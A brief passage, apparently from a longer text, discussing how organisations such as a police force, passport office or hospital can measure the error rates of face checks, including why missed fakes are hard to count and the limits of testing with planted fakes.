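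A police force or a passport office can use the same methods if it establishes the correct answer by some means other than looking at the same faces again. Missed fakes are harder to count, because the specialists who check the sample may also think they are genuine. The hospital would therefore have to plant its own fakes. The result would apply only to fakes like those, and an attacker may use a different kind.
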